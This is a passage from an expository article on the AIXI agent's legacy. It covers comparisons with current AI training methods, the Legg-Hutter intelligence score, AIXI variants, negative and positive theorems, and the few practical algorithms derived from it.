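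Genewein and colleagues also compare current practice to AIXI. Developers train a large predictor on very broad data and then add planning or reinforcement learning, much as AIXI combines a universal predictor with expectimax. Genewein and colleagues think this resemblance gives some support to the view that current methods could go well beyond human ability, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The comparison doesn't include a bound on how far current systems differ from AIXI, and the same problem arises in the dispute over whether language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

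### What later work has taken from AIXI

AIXI's definitions have been its most widely used part. The Legg-Hutter score gave researchers a formal definition of general intelligence, and Hutter reports that people have used practical versions of it to rank simple systems consistently. AIXI also gave alignment researchers a fully specified agent whose failures they could discuss precisely. Self-AIXI, AIQI and the embedded agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* all start from Hutter's formula and change one part, such as the planner or the boundary between agent and environment.

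Many of the theorems that followed are negative, including those on incomputability, bad priors and the limits of asymptotic optimality. They show designers of general learning agents which guarantees are impossible and which need extra exploration. The positive results include Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies and results on agents that learn to play unknown games against one another. The error bounds for universal prediction, on which much recent work on neural networks relies, come from Solomonoff's theory and would exist without AIXI.

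Few working algorithms have come from AIXI. MC-AIXI-CTW and AIQI-CTW learn simple games, and both take their predictor from existing work on data compression. Hutter also lists Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. However, it descends from Levin's earlier method of searching through programs rather than from AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the theory of AIXI, concede that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.
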